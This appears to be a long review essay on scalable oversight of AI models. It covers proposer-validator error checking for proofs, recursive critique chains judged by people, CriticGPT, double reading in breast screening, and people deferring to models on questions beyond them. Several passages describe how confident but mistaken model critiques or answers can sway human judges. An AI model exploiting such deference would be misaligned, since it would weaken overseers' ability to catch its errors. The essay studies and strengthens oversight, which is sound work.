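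The labels also came from different sources. People labeled the solutions, but GPT-6 Astra decided which alleged errors were substantial. GPT-6 Astra is far stronger than gpt-oss-120b and probably right much more often than the validator, but when the two models share a misunderstanding, the validator's mistake counts as a correct verdict. A solution with six alleged errors also counts six times in the second figure and once in the first.

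The 0.90 figure is good evidence that, when given a specific objection, a model can tell whether it is serious or spurious. An expert deciding which solutions to read needs to know whether this ability leads to better verdicts on the solutions.

### Verdicts on the same solutions

To test that, Nie and colleagues compared the full system, proposer and validator together, with a simpler baseline in which the model votes 16 times on the whole solution. This is a fairer test because both methods judge the same solutions against the same labels, and the full system loses points whenever the proposer misses a fatal error or the validator confirms an error that isn't there.

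They used two more problem sets. Putnam100 has solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university math competition, and Hard2Verify (H2V) has 200 model-written solutions to competition-level problems. For each method, they chose the threshold that rejected the most invalid solutions while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. The table gives the true rejection rates for gpt-oss-120b.

| Problem set | Invalid / valid solutions | Voting on whole solutions | Checking alleged errors | Checking with a trained validator |
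|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 58 / 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| H2V | 163 / 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 59 / 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

If 5% of research solutions are valid and each method rejects 5% of the valid ones, then after voting an expert has to read about 14 accepted solutions to find each valid one. Checking alleged errors lowers this to about 9, and the trained validator lowers it to between 8 and 9. This is a useful reduction, but even the best version still accepts more than a third of the invalid solutions.

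The validator can reject an invalid solution for the wrong reason, by confirming a spurious error, and the rejection still counts as a success. This doesn't matter to an expert who only wants fewer solutions to read, but it matters a lot if the alleged error goes back to the model as feedback, because the model would then learn to correct something that wasn't wrong.

### Why more votes do not help

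The full system does more work per solution than 16 votes, so the voting baseline might simply need more votes. But when Nie and colleagues raised the number from 16 to 64, its true rejection rate at the 5% ceiling went from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam100 and stayed at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval. (These figures differ slightly from the table because they come from a single ordering of the votes.)

Extra votes only give a more precise estimate of how often the model rejects a solution. If the model rejects a certain valid proof 80% of the time and a certain invalid one 60% of the time, a thousand votes on each will almost certainly rank the invalid proof higher. Asking about a specific error changes the question, and therefore how often the model rejects the solution.

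With a limit of about 128,000 tokens per solution on Putnam100, voting rejected 41.4% of the invalid solutions, checking alleged errors rejected 86.2%, and the trained validator rejected 94.8%. Each figure is for the best settings within that limit. The full system had more settings to choose from, because the researchers varied both how finely it split the solution and how often the validator voted. This inflates its result somewhat, but the difference is too large for that to be the whole explanation.

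The gains from adding votes on single errors eventually level off too, but later when the limit on false rejections is strict. On FirstProof-Eval, with no false rejections allowed, going from 10 to 30 votes per alleged error raised the true rejection rate from 38.7% to 56.5%.

### Training the validator

The validator's task has a clear right answer, which makes it suitable for reinforcement learning. The model judges the same alleged error eight times, and each verdict earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. If the alleged error should not cause the solution to be judged wrong, "not real" and "minor" both earn the reward.

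Alleged errors in valid solutions are easy to label, because none of them can be fatal. Invalid solutions are harder, because knowing that a proof fails doesn't tell you which objection is right. To make training labels for the validator, Nie and colleagues therefore showed the proposer and the untrained validator the reference answer. They labeled an alleged error substantial only if at least three of the untrained validator's five verdicts agreed, and discarded the rest. They also dropped examples that the untrained validator always got right, which left 1,687.

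This screening helped a little. When they instead treated alleged errors in invalid solutions as substantial without checking each one, the trained validator's true rejection rate fell by 4.8 points on Putnam100, 2.3 on FirstProof-Eval and 0.6 on H2V.

The gains from training the validator are uneven. Training brought no gain on H2V, and Nie and colleagues explain that the untrained validator was already rejecting nearly every solution in which the proposer had found a fatal error. Better validation cannot help when the proposer has not found such an error. The 4.3-point gain on FirstProof-Eval amounts to two or three solutions out of 59. The gain is large only on Putnam100, and the validator's training data included other Putnam problems.

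### How much weight the numbers bear

FirstProof-Eval has 35 valid solutions and H2V has 37, so a 5% ceiling on false rejections allows one in each. On Putnam100 it allows two. A single valid proof that the validator rates poorly can therefore change the result substantially. When no false rejections were allowed on Putnam100, the untrained system rejected none of the invalid solutions, because any threshold that rejected some of them would also have rejected a valid proof. When two were allowed, it rejected 70.4% of them. The standard deviations that Nie and colleagues report (14.3 points for that figure) come from redrawing the votes on the same solutions, so they do not show how much the results would change with a new set of solutions.

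Putnam100 is also weaker evidence because its valid solutions are official ones from a public archive, while AI models wrote the invalid ones, so the two groups differ in style as well as correctness. A system could improve on this set by becoming more tolerant of the official style without getting better at finding errors. The models may also have seen the official solutions in training. Neither problem affects H2V, where models wrote all the solutions and the problems appeared after the two models under test. H2V and FirstProof-Eval are the better evidence, and the untrained system beats voting by 15 points on H2V and 22 points on FirstProof-Eval.

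The researchers also picked the thresholds using the same valid solutions on which they reported results. This affects both methods, but someone using the system would have to set the threshold in advance. When the researchers instead set the thresholds using 100 other valid Putnam solutions, the system rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones, while voting rejected none. At least two of the 100 valid solutions had received 16 out of 16 votes to reject, so any voting threshold that allowed rejections would have rejected too many valid solutions.

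Even expert labels on whole solutions contain mistakes. Specialists with PhD-level training had annotated H2V step by step, yet Nie and colleagues moved 5 of the 42 solutions labeled valid to the invalid group after re-examining them, and an expert confirmed the changes. One of the five is about a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution claims that every cut must run all the way across. A square divided into a top half and a bottom half, with only the bottom half then cut vertically in two, is a counterexample. The vertical cut stops in the middle of the square, where only two rectangles have a corner. Anyone can check this by drawing it, but the original annotators had marked the step as correct.

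### Would stronger models gain as much?

Nie and colleagues deliberately used weak verifiers, so the size of the gain may depend on how hard the problems are for the judge. With GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model that did better at voting on whole solutions, checking alleged errors raised the true rejection rate on H2V only from 82.9% to 85.7%. On the harder FirstProof-Eval, the rate rose from 42.6% to 60.0%. A model that already judges solutions well gains little from having errors pointed out, so we should expect a frontier model to gain little on these three sets. We should also expect it to gain more on problems that are hard for it, but that is an extrapolation.

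Some evidence comes from the group's work with frontier models. Their system found a mistake in an earlier version of a paper that proves the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed it. Experts confirmed the mistakes that the system reported in the 11 OpenAI preprints, and the main conclusions held after correction.

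This is impressive as a search for errors, but it doesn't test the verdicts. Under the group's own standard for research problems, a mistake is minor if authors can fix it without changing the core of the proof, and a solution with only minor mistakes should pass. The case studies also don't count false alarms or compare the results with those from spending the same effort on reading whole papers.

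Validation also helps when other systems search for the errors. One existing verifier breaks a proof into self-contained blocks and checks each one. When Nie and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b validate the errors this verifier reported on H2V, the true rejection rate at the 5% ceiling on false rejections rose from 89.6% to 94.4%. With no false rejections allowed, it rose from 0% to 92.6%.

### Do people agree more about critiques?

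If critiques are easier to judge than answers, two people should agree more often about critiques. Saunders and colleagues found that labelers agreed about 75% of the time when ranking critiques by helpfulness, and about equally often when ranking answers. But two labelers may both accept one critique saying that a summary leaves out the ending and another saying that it misspells a name, and still disagree about which critique is more helpful. So this result doesn't show whether people agree more often on a yes-or-no verdict about one alleged error.

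Their results on labelers' time are more favourable. In an early trial, labelers working alone spent 6.27 minutes looking for flaws in a summary and found 0.74 on average. With eight model-written critiques to consult, they spent 6.26 minutes and found 1.31. In the main experiment, the writers of the misleading summaries considered 71% of the critiques labelers submitted valid when labelers had help and 73% when they did not. Help from the model did not make labelers noticeably more gullible, but the writers judged more than a quarter of the critiques wrong in both cases.

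The results for code are similar. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. Reviewers agreed with one another more when they rated critiques of this code with the bug description in hand than when they rated critiques of ordinary code with no known bug. McAleese and colleagues warn that when no bug is known, reviewers may struggle to check a critique that makes an obscure claim, or to notice what it has missed. A judge in a critique chain has the same problem, since nobody can provide a list of the real errors.

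McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic model on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases said that the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second reviewer rated supposedly flawless answers without a critique, the rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the first group contains only answers that the critic had flagged. Nobody knew which of these answers really had flaws, so in some of the 24% of cases a confident but mistaken critic may have persuaded the person to lower the rating.

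Saunders and colleagues found the opposite. They gave their largest model pairs of summaries, one honest and one deliberately misleading, and tested two ways of picking the honest one. The model either scored each summary directly for flaws, or wrote several critiques of each summary and used the score of the most helpful one. Direct scoring was more accurate however many critiques the model wrote. They suggest that the helpfulness score may have favoured nitpicks over serious flaws. The validator's separate category for minor errors is meant to prevent this, which may partly explain why Nie and colleagues got a different result. The tasks also differ, because the summaries Saunders and colleagues used were fairly easy to judge directly, so critiques had less to add.

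### Finding an error and correcting it

Other work compares finding an error with correcting it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step answers from Google's PaLM 2 to simple tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects as they change places. In one answer, the model had to put four words in alphabetical order, and its fourth step left out "hypochlorite", although the final list was correct. For four of the five tasks, people without special expertise marked the first mistake in each answer, and they agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of five models, identified the right step, or correctly said there was no mistake, only 53% of the time.

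Tyen and colleagues then told PaLM 2 which step contained the first mistake and had it redo the answer from that point. Depending on the task, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% when the model restarted from a random step. Knowing the location helps a good deal, but most of the wrong answers stayed wrong, so the paper's claim that models "can correct" their errors is stronger than these results support.

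This is weaker support for critique chains than it may seem, because the model always received a true error location and never had to decide whether an accusation was justified, which is the validator's whole job. The experiment shows that difficulty finding errors holds models back, but it doesn't test how well they reject false accusations. When models checked an answer one step at a time instead of all at once, they more often reported mistakes in answers that had none. A proposer that searches a solution part by part risks doing the same.

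These models are now several generations old, but the difficulty has persisted. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find where a student's solution went wrong, even when they were also given the reference solution. So a proposer can miss the error even when it has the right answer.

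## Do people judge more accurately at each higher level?

In a study by Wen and colleagues, graduates answering exam questions were right more often at each higher level of a critique chain. Judges who read other people's work did much better than people answering alone, but their lead over a vote that takes the same amount of work was small, often one or two questions out of 64, and may be due to chance.

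### The exams and the judges

The 32 participants all had bachelor's degrees, 22 of them in science or engineering, and most had worked full-time labeling data. They worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. The English set came from CET-6, a test for Chinese university students that few of the participants had passed, and had one question on each passage of 400 to 450 words. The math set used only the first ten multiple-choice questions of each high school test paper, because the questions get harder later in the paper. The third set tested Chinese reading at the level of the college entrance exam. The last two sets came from the civil service exam. One covered logic, language and numbers, and the other had visual puzzles about patterns of shapes.

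The time limit was 20 minutes per question at every level. The researchers enforced it through deadlines for whole packages of questions, so participants could spend longer on a hard one. The researchers assigned participants to levels at random, so better scores at a higher level should come from what the judges had to read.

The table gives the share of verdicts, in percent, that matched the answer key. Only two exams went as far as C3.

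| Exam | Answer | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CET-6 English | 49.11 | 58.13 | 60.94 | 67.19 |
| School math | 66.29 | 82.50 | 90.62 | 93.75 |
| Chinese reading | 71.56 | 78.65 | 84.38 | – |
| Shape puzzles | 65.00 | 75.00 | 79.69 | – |
| Civil service | 69.69 | 84.38 | 85.94 | – |

Most of the improvement came at C1, which beat a single answer by 7 to 16 points. C2 added another 1.6 to 8 points. In math the gains shrank at each level, from 16 points to 8 to 3, while in English they were 9, 3 and then 6.

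### Time and confidence

In the next table, each cell gives the average minutes for one text and then the writer's confidence on the five-point scale.

| Exam | Answer | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CET-6 English | 18.36 / 3.07 | 17.03 / 3.25 | 15.82 / 3.52 | 14.23 / 3.77 |
| School math | 14.58 / 3.20 | 14.62 / 3.86 | 15.48 / 3.98 | 14.14 / 4.03 |
| Chinese reading | 17.81 / 3.82 | 13.91 / 4.03 | 10.25 / 4.08 | – |
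| Shape puzzles | 16.74 / 3.89 | 16.01 / 4.21 | 15.02 / 4.31 | – |
| Civil service | 16.26 / 3.83 | 15.48 / 4.03 | 12.58 / 4.03 | – |

On four of the exams, each higher level took less time, even though the judge had more to read. The exception was math, where a C2 took longer than an answer. One C2 verdict on CET-6 took about 87 minutes of human work, including the time spent on the answers and critiques it was based on.

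Confidence rose almost everywhere, and accuracy rose with it, so the judges were not just becoming more trusting. But a judge's confidence is a poor guide to how often they are right. People answering the shape puzzles and the math questions were right about equally often (65% and 66%), but their average confidence was 3.89 on the puzzles and 3.20 on the math. A supervisor without an answer key could not tell from these ratings which verdicts to rely on.

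### The same work spent on votes

The fairer comparison is between one C2 and a majority vote that takes equal effort, either of five answers or of three C1s.

| Exam | Vote of five answers | Vote of three C1s | One C2 | Lead of the C2 over the C1 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CET-6 English | 55.80 | 60.78 | 60.94 | 0.16 |
| School math | 81.81 | 86.61 | 90.62 | 4.01 |
| Chinese reading | 79.69 | 84.38 | 84.38 | 0.00 |
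| Shape puzzles | 78.12 | 77.08 | 79.69 | 2.61 |
| Civil service | 83.59 | 84.90 | 85.94 | 1.04 |

On the shape puzzles, the vote of five answers did better than the vote of three C1s, so C2 beat the best alternative by only 1.57 points.

On CET-6, C3 was 3.91 points more accurate than the best equal-effort vote, which combined five C1s and reached 63.28%. On math, C3 was 2.60 points more accurate than the best equal-effort vote, which combined three C2s and reached 91.15%.

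The evidence for C1s is stronger than for the levels above them. Averaged over the five exams, a single C1 was right 75.7% of the time and a vote of five answers 75.8%. A C1 takes as much work as three answers, so it did about as well as the vote with three-fifths of the effort. On these questions, it was better to have a third person read two answers than to ask three more people to answer from scratch.

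The naive vote, which only counts the verdicts in the chain, is easier to beat. The C2s beat it by 3 to 9 points, and Wen and colleagues conclude that the judges contribute new insight. They probably do, but this baseline is too weak to show how much. It gives the two original answers as much weight as the two critiques, although the critiques are right more often. A judge who copied a randomly chosen C1 would beat the naive vote on all five exams. The C2s also beat the average C1, by 1.6 points on the civil service questions and 8.1 on math, so the judges were doing more than copying.

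### How much of this could be luck?

Each question is worth 1.56 points. If we treat the 64 questions as a sample of those the exam could have contained, then the standard error of a score, which measures how far it typically strays through sampling alone, is

√(p(1 − p) / 64)

where p is the accuracy. For a single verdict per question this gives 6.1 points for a C2 on CET-6, about 4.5 for a C2 on Chinese reading, and 3.0 for a C3 on math. Every lead over the best vote is smaller than one standard error of the C2 or C3 score, apart from the C2's lead on math, which is slightly larger.

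The sampling error shows up elsewhere in the results. In the Chinese reading task, the two answers that the critics read were right 64.84% of the time. This figure comes from the naive vote at C1, which scores the same as picking one of the two answers at random. The average over all the answers collected was 71.56%. The difference of almost 7 points comes only from which answers went into the chain.

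Comparing a C2 with a vote is somewhat more precise than these standard errors suggest, because both face the same questions and tend to get the same hard ones wrong. Only the questions that one method gets right and the other gets wrong matter. The largest lead, 4.01 points on math, is a net gain of two or three questions. Suppose the C2 was right on three questions where the vote was wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the two methods were equally good, all three questions would favor the C2 by chance one time in eight. Any question that favored the vote would make the evidence weaker.

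Across the five exams, the C2s got five more questions right than the C1 votes, out of 320. If the two methods gave different results on about 30 of those questions, chance alone would quite often give one of them a lead of five or six.

Still, the C2 never fell behind the vote of C1s, and the C3 was ahead on both exams where the researchers tried it. A consistent small advantage is what we would expect if the chain helped a little. But confirming a true gain of 1.5 points would take roughly 3,500 questions, assuming the two methods differ on one question in ten, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

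Wen and colleagues report no significance tests or margins of error for these comparisons, but they write that the results validate the claim that a critique of a critique is easier than a critique, and demonstrate that this holds recursively. The first claim has fair support if "easier" means quicker and no less accurate. The second rests on two exams, where the C3 was more accurate than the average C2 by the equivalent of four questions in English and two in math.

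### What the experiment leaves open

The vote is an imperfect control because it counts only the options chosen, while a C2 judge can read and weigh four pieces of reasoning. One could test whether the critiques themselves help by giving another judge four independent answers with their reasoning, which would also take five units of work. If both judges scored the same, the benefit would come from having a person read several attempts, and the levels would add nothing.

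A C2 judge can also be right without help from the critiques, and the human results do not show how often this happened. Participants had a real chance of solving many of these questions unaided, and in math they did so two-thirds of the time.

Wen and colleagues also don't state whether a participant could see the same question at two levels. With 32 people rotating through the levels, preventing this was possible. If it did happen, some judges had an advantage unrelated to critiques, because they had already seen the question.

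Everyone who wrote an answer or critique in the experiment was trying to get the question right, so no one wrote a wrong answer designed to survive criticism. Honest mistakes often leave a visible flaw in the reasoning, such as a misread sentence. The questions were also all multiple-choice, which makes judging easier because two critics who disagree narrow the options to two.

### Two readers and an arbitrator

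Breast cancer screening uses a similar arrangement on a far larger scale. In England, two trained readers examine each woman's mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. When they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small group makes the final decision. The two readings correspond to two answers and the arbitration to a C1, with no equivalent of a C2.

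*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), by Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, analysed a year of routine records for 805,206 women at 33 English centres. Eleven centres sent disagreements to a third reader and 22 used a consensus process, according to *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Recalling women on the first reader's judgement alone would have given a recall rate of 4.76%. Recalling every woman whom either reader picked out would have raised this to 6.19%. After arbitration, the rate was 4.08%.

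The centres found 7,055 cancers, including 627 (8.9%) that only the second reader had picked up. Adding a second reader and an arbitrator therefore found more cancers while sending fewer women for tests than the first reader would have sent. This is an improvement rather than just a change in caution, which would have moved both numbers in the same direction. The sample is also large enough to establish that fewer women were recalled. The rates of 4.76% and 4.08% differ by less than one percentage point, but each has a margin of error of only about 0.05 points, whereas the exam experiment cannot reliably detect a gap of four points.

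The 627 extra cancers are a gross gain, and the net gain is smaller by an unknown amount, because arbitration can dismiss a cancer that the first reader spotted. A woman whom the arbitrator clears has no further tests, so her cancer would not be among the 7,055, although the first reader working alone would have found it. The extra cancers were also smaller on average, at 14.2 mm against 16.7 mm for invasive ones, and more of them were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts. Finding these sooner may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for some that would never have caused harm.

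Arbitration adds little work because it happens only when the readers disagree, which they did for about 3.5% of women in a larger set of records from the same English trial. Even if an arbitration takes five times as long as one reading, the whole procedure takes the time of about 2.2 readings per woman. A C1 in the exam experiment takes the work of three answers, because a critic reviews every question whether or not the two answers agree. The drawback of arbitrating only disagreements is that nobody looks again when both readers make the same mistake.

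*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, a Norwegian study of 487,118 screenings, gives some idea of how many cancers can be missed this way. Of the 911 cancers that appeared between one screening and the next, 735 were in women whom both readers had passed as clear, so arbitration could not have caught them. Some of these cancers may have been invisible or absent at the time of screening, so they were not necessarily all mistakes.

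### When the second reader knows what the first decided

The English records can also be used to test whether readers influence each other. Some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second, and others leave it visible. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two practices across 1,119,191 women. When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed an estimated 69.8% of the time if the decision was hidden and 74.7% if it was visible. When the first reader had not recalled the woman, seeing the decision made almost no difference.

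Some second readers apparently agreed to recalls they would not have made on their own, so those cases skipped arbitration. Centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second recalled slightly fewer women in the end (3.96% against 4.16%), and a larger share of those they recalled had cancer (22.1% against 20.6%). They found about as many cancers as the other centres. Cooper and colleagues warn that the centres may differ in other ways. First readers, who have no earlier decision to copy, also recalled fewer women at centres that hid their decisions, which suggests that they do.

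For a critique chain, this is a reason to keep critics at the same level from seeing each other's work, as the exam experiment did when each C1 judged the two answers separately. From C2 upwards, every judge has to read the lower-level verdicts in order to judge them. Some of the agreement at higher levels may therefore come from the influence of those verdicts, which improves the score when the lower-level critics are right but hides their mistakes when they are wrong.

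### What arbitrators throw away

An arbitrator who dismisses false alarms will also dismiss some correct ones. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They took past mammograms from two London centres, with more than three years of follow-up, and had 22 readers work in pairs to arbitrate the cases afresh. After exclusions, the study included 45,602 women.

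The centres found cancer in 352 women at the time, and at least one of the two original readers had recalled each of them. The new arbitrators upheld 92.6% of these recalls and wrongly cleared the other 26 women. But they also reduced false alarms. At least one reader had recalled 8.7% of the women without cancer, and after arbitration the rate fell to 3.5%.

In a second arm, an AI system from Google replaced the second reader. The final results were about as good as with two people, and the readers looked at half as many mammograms, though arbitration cases rose by 53%. Among women whose cancers the original screening had missed and that came to light later, at least one of the first reader and the AI recalled about a third, compared with roughly one in seven when two people read the mammograms. Arbitrators then overturned most of these recalls, leaving about 8% in the AI arm and 6% in the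 human arm, which erased nearly all of the AI's advantage.

Across all types, the arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. They also correctly overruled it in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases in which it had recalled a woman without cancer. Some scepticism was justified, since 8,148 of the 8,732 cases they arbitrated involved women without cancer.

Warren and colleagues examined the 84 of the 93 wrongly overruled cases in which experts had marked where the cancer was. In 36 of them, the AI had not marked the cancer, so the arbitrators saw the wrong spot and had good reason to dismiss it. In the other 48, it had marked at least one cancer correctly, though often along with areas that had none. The AI drew boxes on the image but gave no confidence score for them and did not indicate what kind of abnormality it had found. It also did not use earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators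 often had, and some arbitrators may have cleared a woman because nothing seemed to have changed since her last screening.

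## Can people use the chain to judge a model that outperforms them?

The arbitrators in breast screening were trained to do the AI's job. Wen and colleagues tried a harder arrangement, in which a model wrote the answers and critiques, and people who did worse than the model on the same questions gave the final verdict. These people were usually right more often than the answers and critiques they judged. But their advantage tended to be smaller where the model outperformed them by more, and the scores do not show that they judged the critiques well.

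### Questions beyond the judges

The models were Qwen2.5-7B and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, both from the Chinese company Alibaba. The judges were the graduates from the human-only experiment. The math questions were the last two, and hardest, multiple-choice questions on each high school exam. The English questions were reading questions from TEM4, a test for Chinese students majoring in English.

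The model wrote two texts at every level below the person's. The person read all of them and answered the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and each score for people comes directly after the score for the model's texts one level below.

| Exam and model | People alone | Model's answer | People's C1 | Model's C1 | People's C2 | Model's C2 | People's C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
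| Math, 7B | 43.75 | 46.09 | 53.12 | 47.66 | 56.25 | 50.78 | 54.69 |
| Math, 72B | 43.75 | 63.28 | 68.75 | 61.72 | 70.31 | 64.06 | 65.62 |
| English, 7B | 34.38 | 52.34 | 59.38 | 61.72 | 67.19 | 64.84 | 64.06 |
| English, 72B | 34.38 | 65.62 | 67.19 | 65.62 | 64.06 | 67.97 | 71.88 |

People scored higher than the model's texts one level below in 10 of 12 comparisons, by up to 8.6 points. If people and the model were equally good and the comparisons were independent, people would win ten or more about 2% of the time. The comparisons share questions and judges, so the evidence is weaker than the 2% figure suggests. The result is still encouraging, because people working alone trailed the model in all four cases.

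We can also compare people's critiques with the model's at the same level. A person's C1 and the model's C1 judge the same two answers, so the model's C1 is what a supervisor would get by asking the model once more. In math, people beat the model at C1 and C2 in both cases, by 5 to 7 points. In English, they won two of the four comparisons and lost two, so there is no sign that a human judge added anything.

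Wen and colleagues did not report majority votes for this experiment. At equal effort, a majority vote among five answers from the 72B model might have done as well as the people at C2.

### Which level to stop at

In three of the four cases, people did worse at C3 than at C2. The scores are consistent with 64 questions per case, which would make 256 verdicts per level. By that count, people were right on 159 at C1, 165 at C2 and 164 at C3. The model's texts kept improving up to C2, so people's average lead over those at the level below fell from about 5 points at C1 and C2 to about 2 points at C3.

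The exception was English with the 72B model, where C2 was people's worst level and C3 their best. Choosing the best level in each case would give an average of 66.4%, compared with 64.5% for always stopping at C2. A supervisor without an answer key has to pick the level in advance, so they cannot count on the extra two points.

The judges' confidence would not have helped with the choice. In that exceptional case, they were right more often at C3 than at C1 but slightly less confident (3.81 out of 5, compared with 3.88).

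The judges saved time mainly in English, where answering alone took 22.4 minutes and a critique took 15 to 18. In math, an answer took 23.2 minutes, and every critique stage took more than 21 except C3 with the 7B model, which took 16.6.

### The questions that Wen and colleagues removed

Wen and colleagues removed the questions that models always or never solved, because uniform outputs give a critic nothing to work with. This makes sense for testing whether judges can tell right texts from wrong ones, but it also removes the errors that a supervisor most needs to catch. If a model answered 96 to the shirt question every time, the question would not appear in the experiment. Both of the model's answers would agree, its critics would probably agree too, and a judge would have no reason to look closer.

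This could raise or lower people's measured lead, because a judge can't beat the model on questions it always gets right and can't do worse than the model on questions it always gets wrong. We can't tell from the accuracy figures how often people would approve wrong answers on the full exams.

### The size of the gap

The method is meant to let people supervise systems far more capable than they are, so it matters how their lead changes as the gap in ability widens. In math, the 7B model's answers were right only 2 points more often than people's, and people's lead over the model's texts averaged 6.5 points across the three levels. The average lead was 3.9 points in English with the 7B model, where the accuracy gap was 18 points, and 5.2 points in math with the 72B model, where the gap was 20 points. In English with the 72B model, the gap was 31 points and the average lead was 1.3.

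Four noisy cases that mix two subjects cannot establish a trend. But if the gains came from what people already knew, we would expect judges to add less as the model's lead over them grows, which is the pattern here.

### Oversight, a hint or a second opinion

People may have read the critiques, worked out which reasoning was sound and corrected the model, which would be real oversight. They may instead have treated the model's texts as a hint, answering from their own knowledge when they could and copying the model when they couldn't. Or seeing two opinions may have helped them by narrowing the options and showing where there was doubt.

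We can estimate how far the hint explanation goes. Assume that each question has four options and that people either know the answer or guess. Someone who scores 43.75% then knows a quarter of the answers, because 25% plus a quarter of the remaining 75% is 43.75%. By the same reasoning, someone who scores 34.38% knows an eighth. If these people answer when they know and otherwise copy one of the model's texts at random, their expected score is

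k + (1 − k) × a

where k is the share of answers they know and a is the accuracy of the model's texts. The table compares people's actual scores with this strategy's expected scores, which are in brackets.

| Exam and model | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, 7B | 53.1 (59.6) | 56.3 (60.7) | 54.7 (63.1) |
| Math, 72B | 68.8 (72.5) | 70.3 (71.3) | 65.6 (73.0) |
| English, 7B | 59.4 (58.3) | 67.2 (66.5) | 64.1 (69.2) |
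| English, 72B | 67.2 (69.9) | 64.1 (69.9) | 71.9 (72.0) |

People beat the strategy in two of twelve cases, by about a point each time. The calculation overstates how well the strategy would do, because the model probably often gets right the same questions that people know, and people sometimes think they know an answer when they don't. So the calculation does not show that the judges were copying, but people could get scores like these without any skill at judging critiques.

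The second-opinion explanation could also account for much of the lead. Suppose the judge always sides with one of the model's two texts. Exactly one text is right on a share d of the questions, and on these questions the judge picks it with probability q. The judge's lead over the average text is then d × (q − ½). A judge who knows the answers to a quarter of these questions and guesses on the rest picks the right text 62.5% of the time. If d is 40%, this gives a lead of 5 percentage points, close to people's average lead in math. Wen and colleagues do not report how often the model's texts disagreed.

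A control group of judges who read four independent answers instead of the chain would show whether several opinions are enough, as it would for the human-only experiment. This experiment would also need a second control group that sees only the options the model's texts chose, without the reasoning. If that group does as well as the others, the model's texts work only as a hint. The critiques are useful only if judges who read the chain do better than both control groups.

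The researchers should also report accuracy separately for questions where all the model's texts support the same wrong option. Judges can get those questions right only by examining the reasoning or already knowing the answer, because copying the model or choosing between its opinions leads to the wrong option.

### Help from a single critic

Most other experiments gave people only one level of help. In the 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, labelers found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could see critiques from a model. When the same model wrote both the summary and the critiques, labelers found something to criticise 54% of the time alone and 78% of the time with help. With help, their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the extra flaws were minor, though they found more serious ones too. Labelers edited only 15% of the model critiques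 they used.

The model in that study was not better than people at the task. Labelers could judge the summaries themselves, and they rated human-written critiques as helpful more often than the model's. The study therefore shows that a weaker critic can help people notice things, but it did not test whether people can supervise a stronger model.

McAleese and colleagues came closer to that situation in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code. Their human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review, but CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs that other programmers had planted. The researchers then gave some reviewers a CriticGPT review as a first draft. These reviewers often deleted its comments and less often added their own.

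On bugs that had turned up in ordinary work, these joint reviews were more thorough than reviews people wrote alone and about as thorough as CriticGPT's. They also contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews. People therefore added little to the search for errors but helped throw out false alarms, which is the validator's job in a single-error check. The researchers did not test whether models learn better from feedback that people give with a critic's help, because that would have required running the whole training process both with and without the critic.

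### When people defer to the model

In 2022, Anthropic reported that people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed those conversations in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. The researchers suggest that some of the gain came from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This is the strategy in the calculation above, and it stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

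They then designed an experiment on subjects people would know very little about. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was usually right, and it was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. They guessed, questioned the model, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have reached by always copying the model.

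On the one question per person where the model was wrong, only 72 of the 192 participants gave the right answer, which is worse than chance. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues classified 40 as cases where questioning worked, because people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by probing it in different ways. People can therefore catch errors by a model that knows more than they do, but here they did so in about a fifth of the cases where the model was wrong.

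Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They moved less towards the model's answer than the other participants did, and they were right more often when the model was wrong. But their overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73% compared with 69%), and their stated probabilities were less accurate.

In a second study, participants checked a model's long answers online. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. A judge who has done some checking may therefore be harder to convince that an answer is wrong than a judge who has done none.

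### Two suggestions from the model

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, came close to testing the second-opinion explanation directly. For the questions on which GPT-5 mini was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation and no critique.

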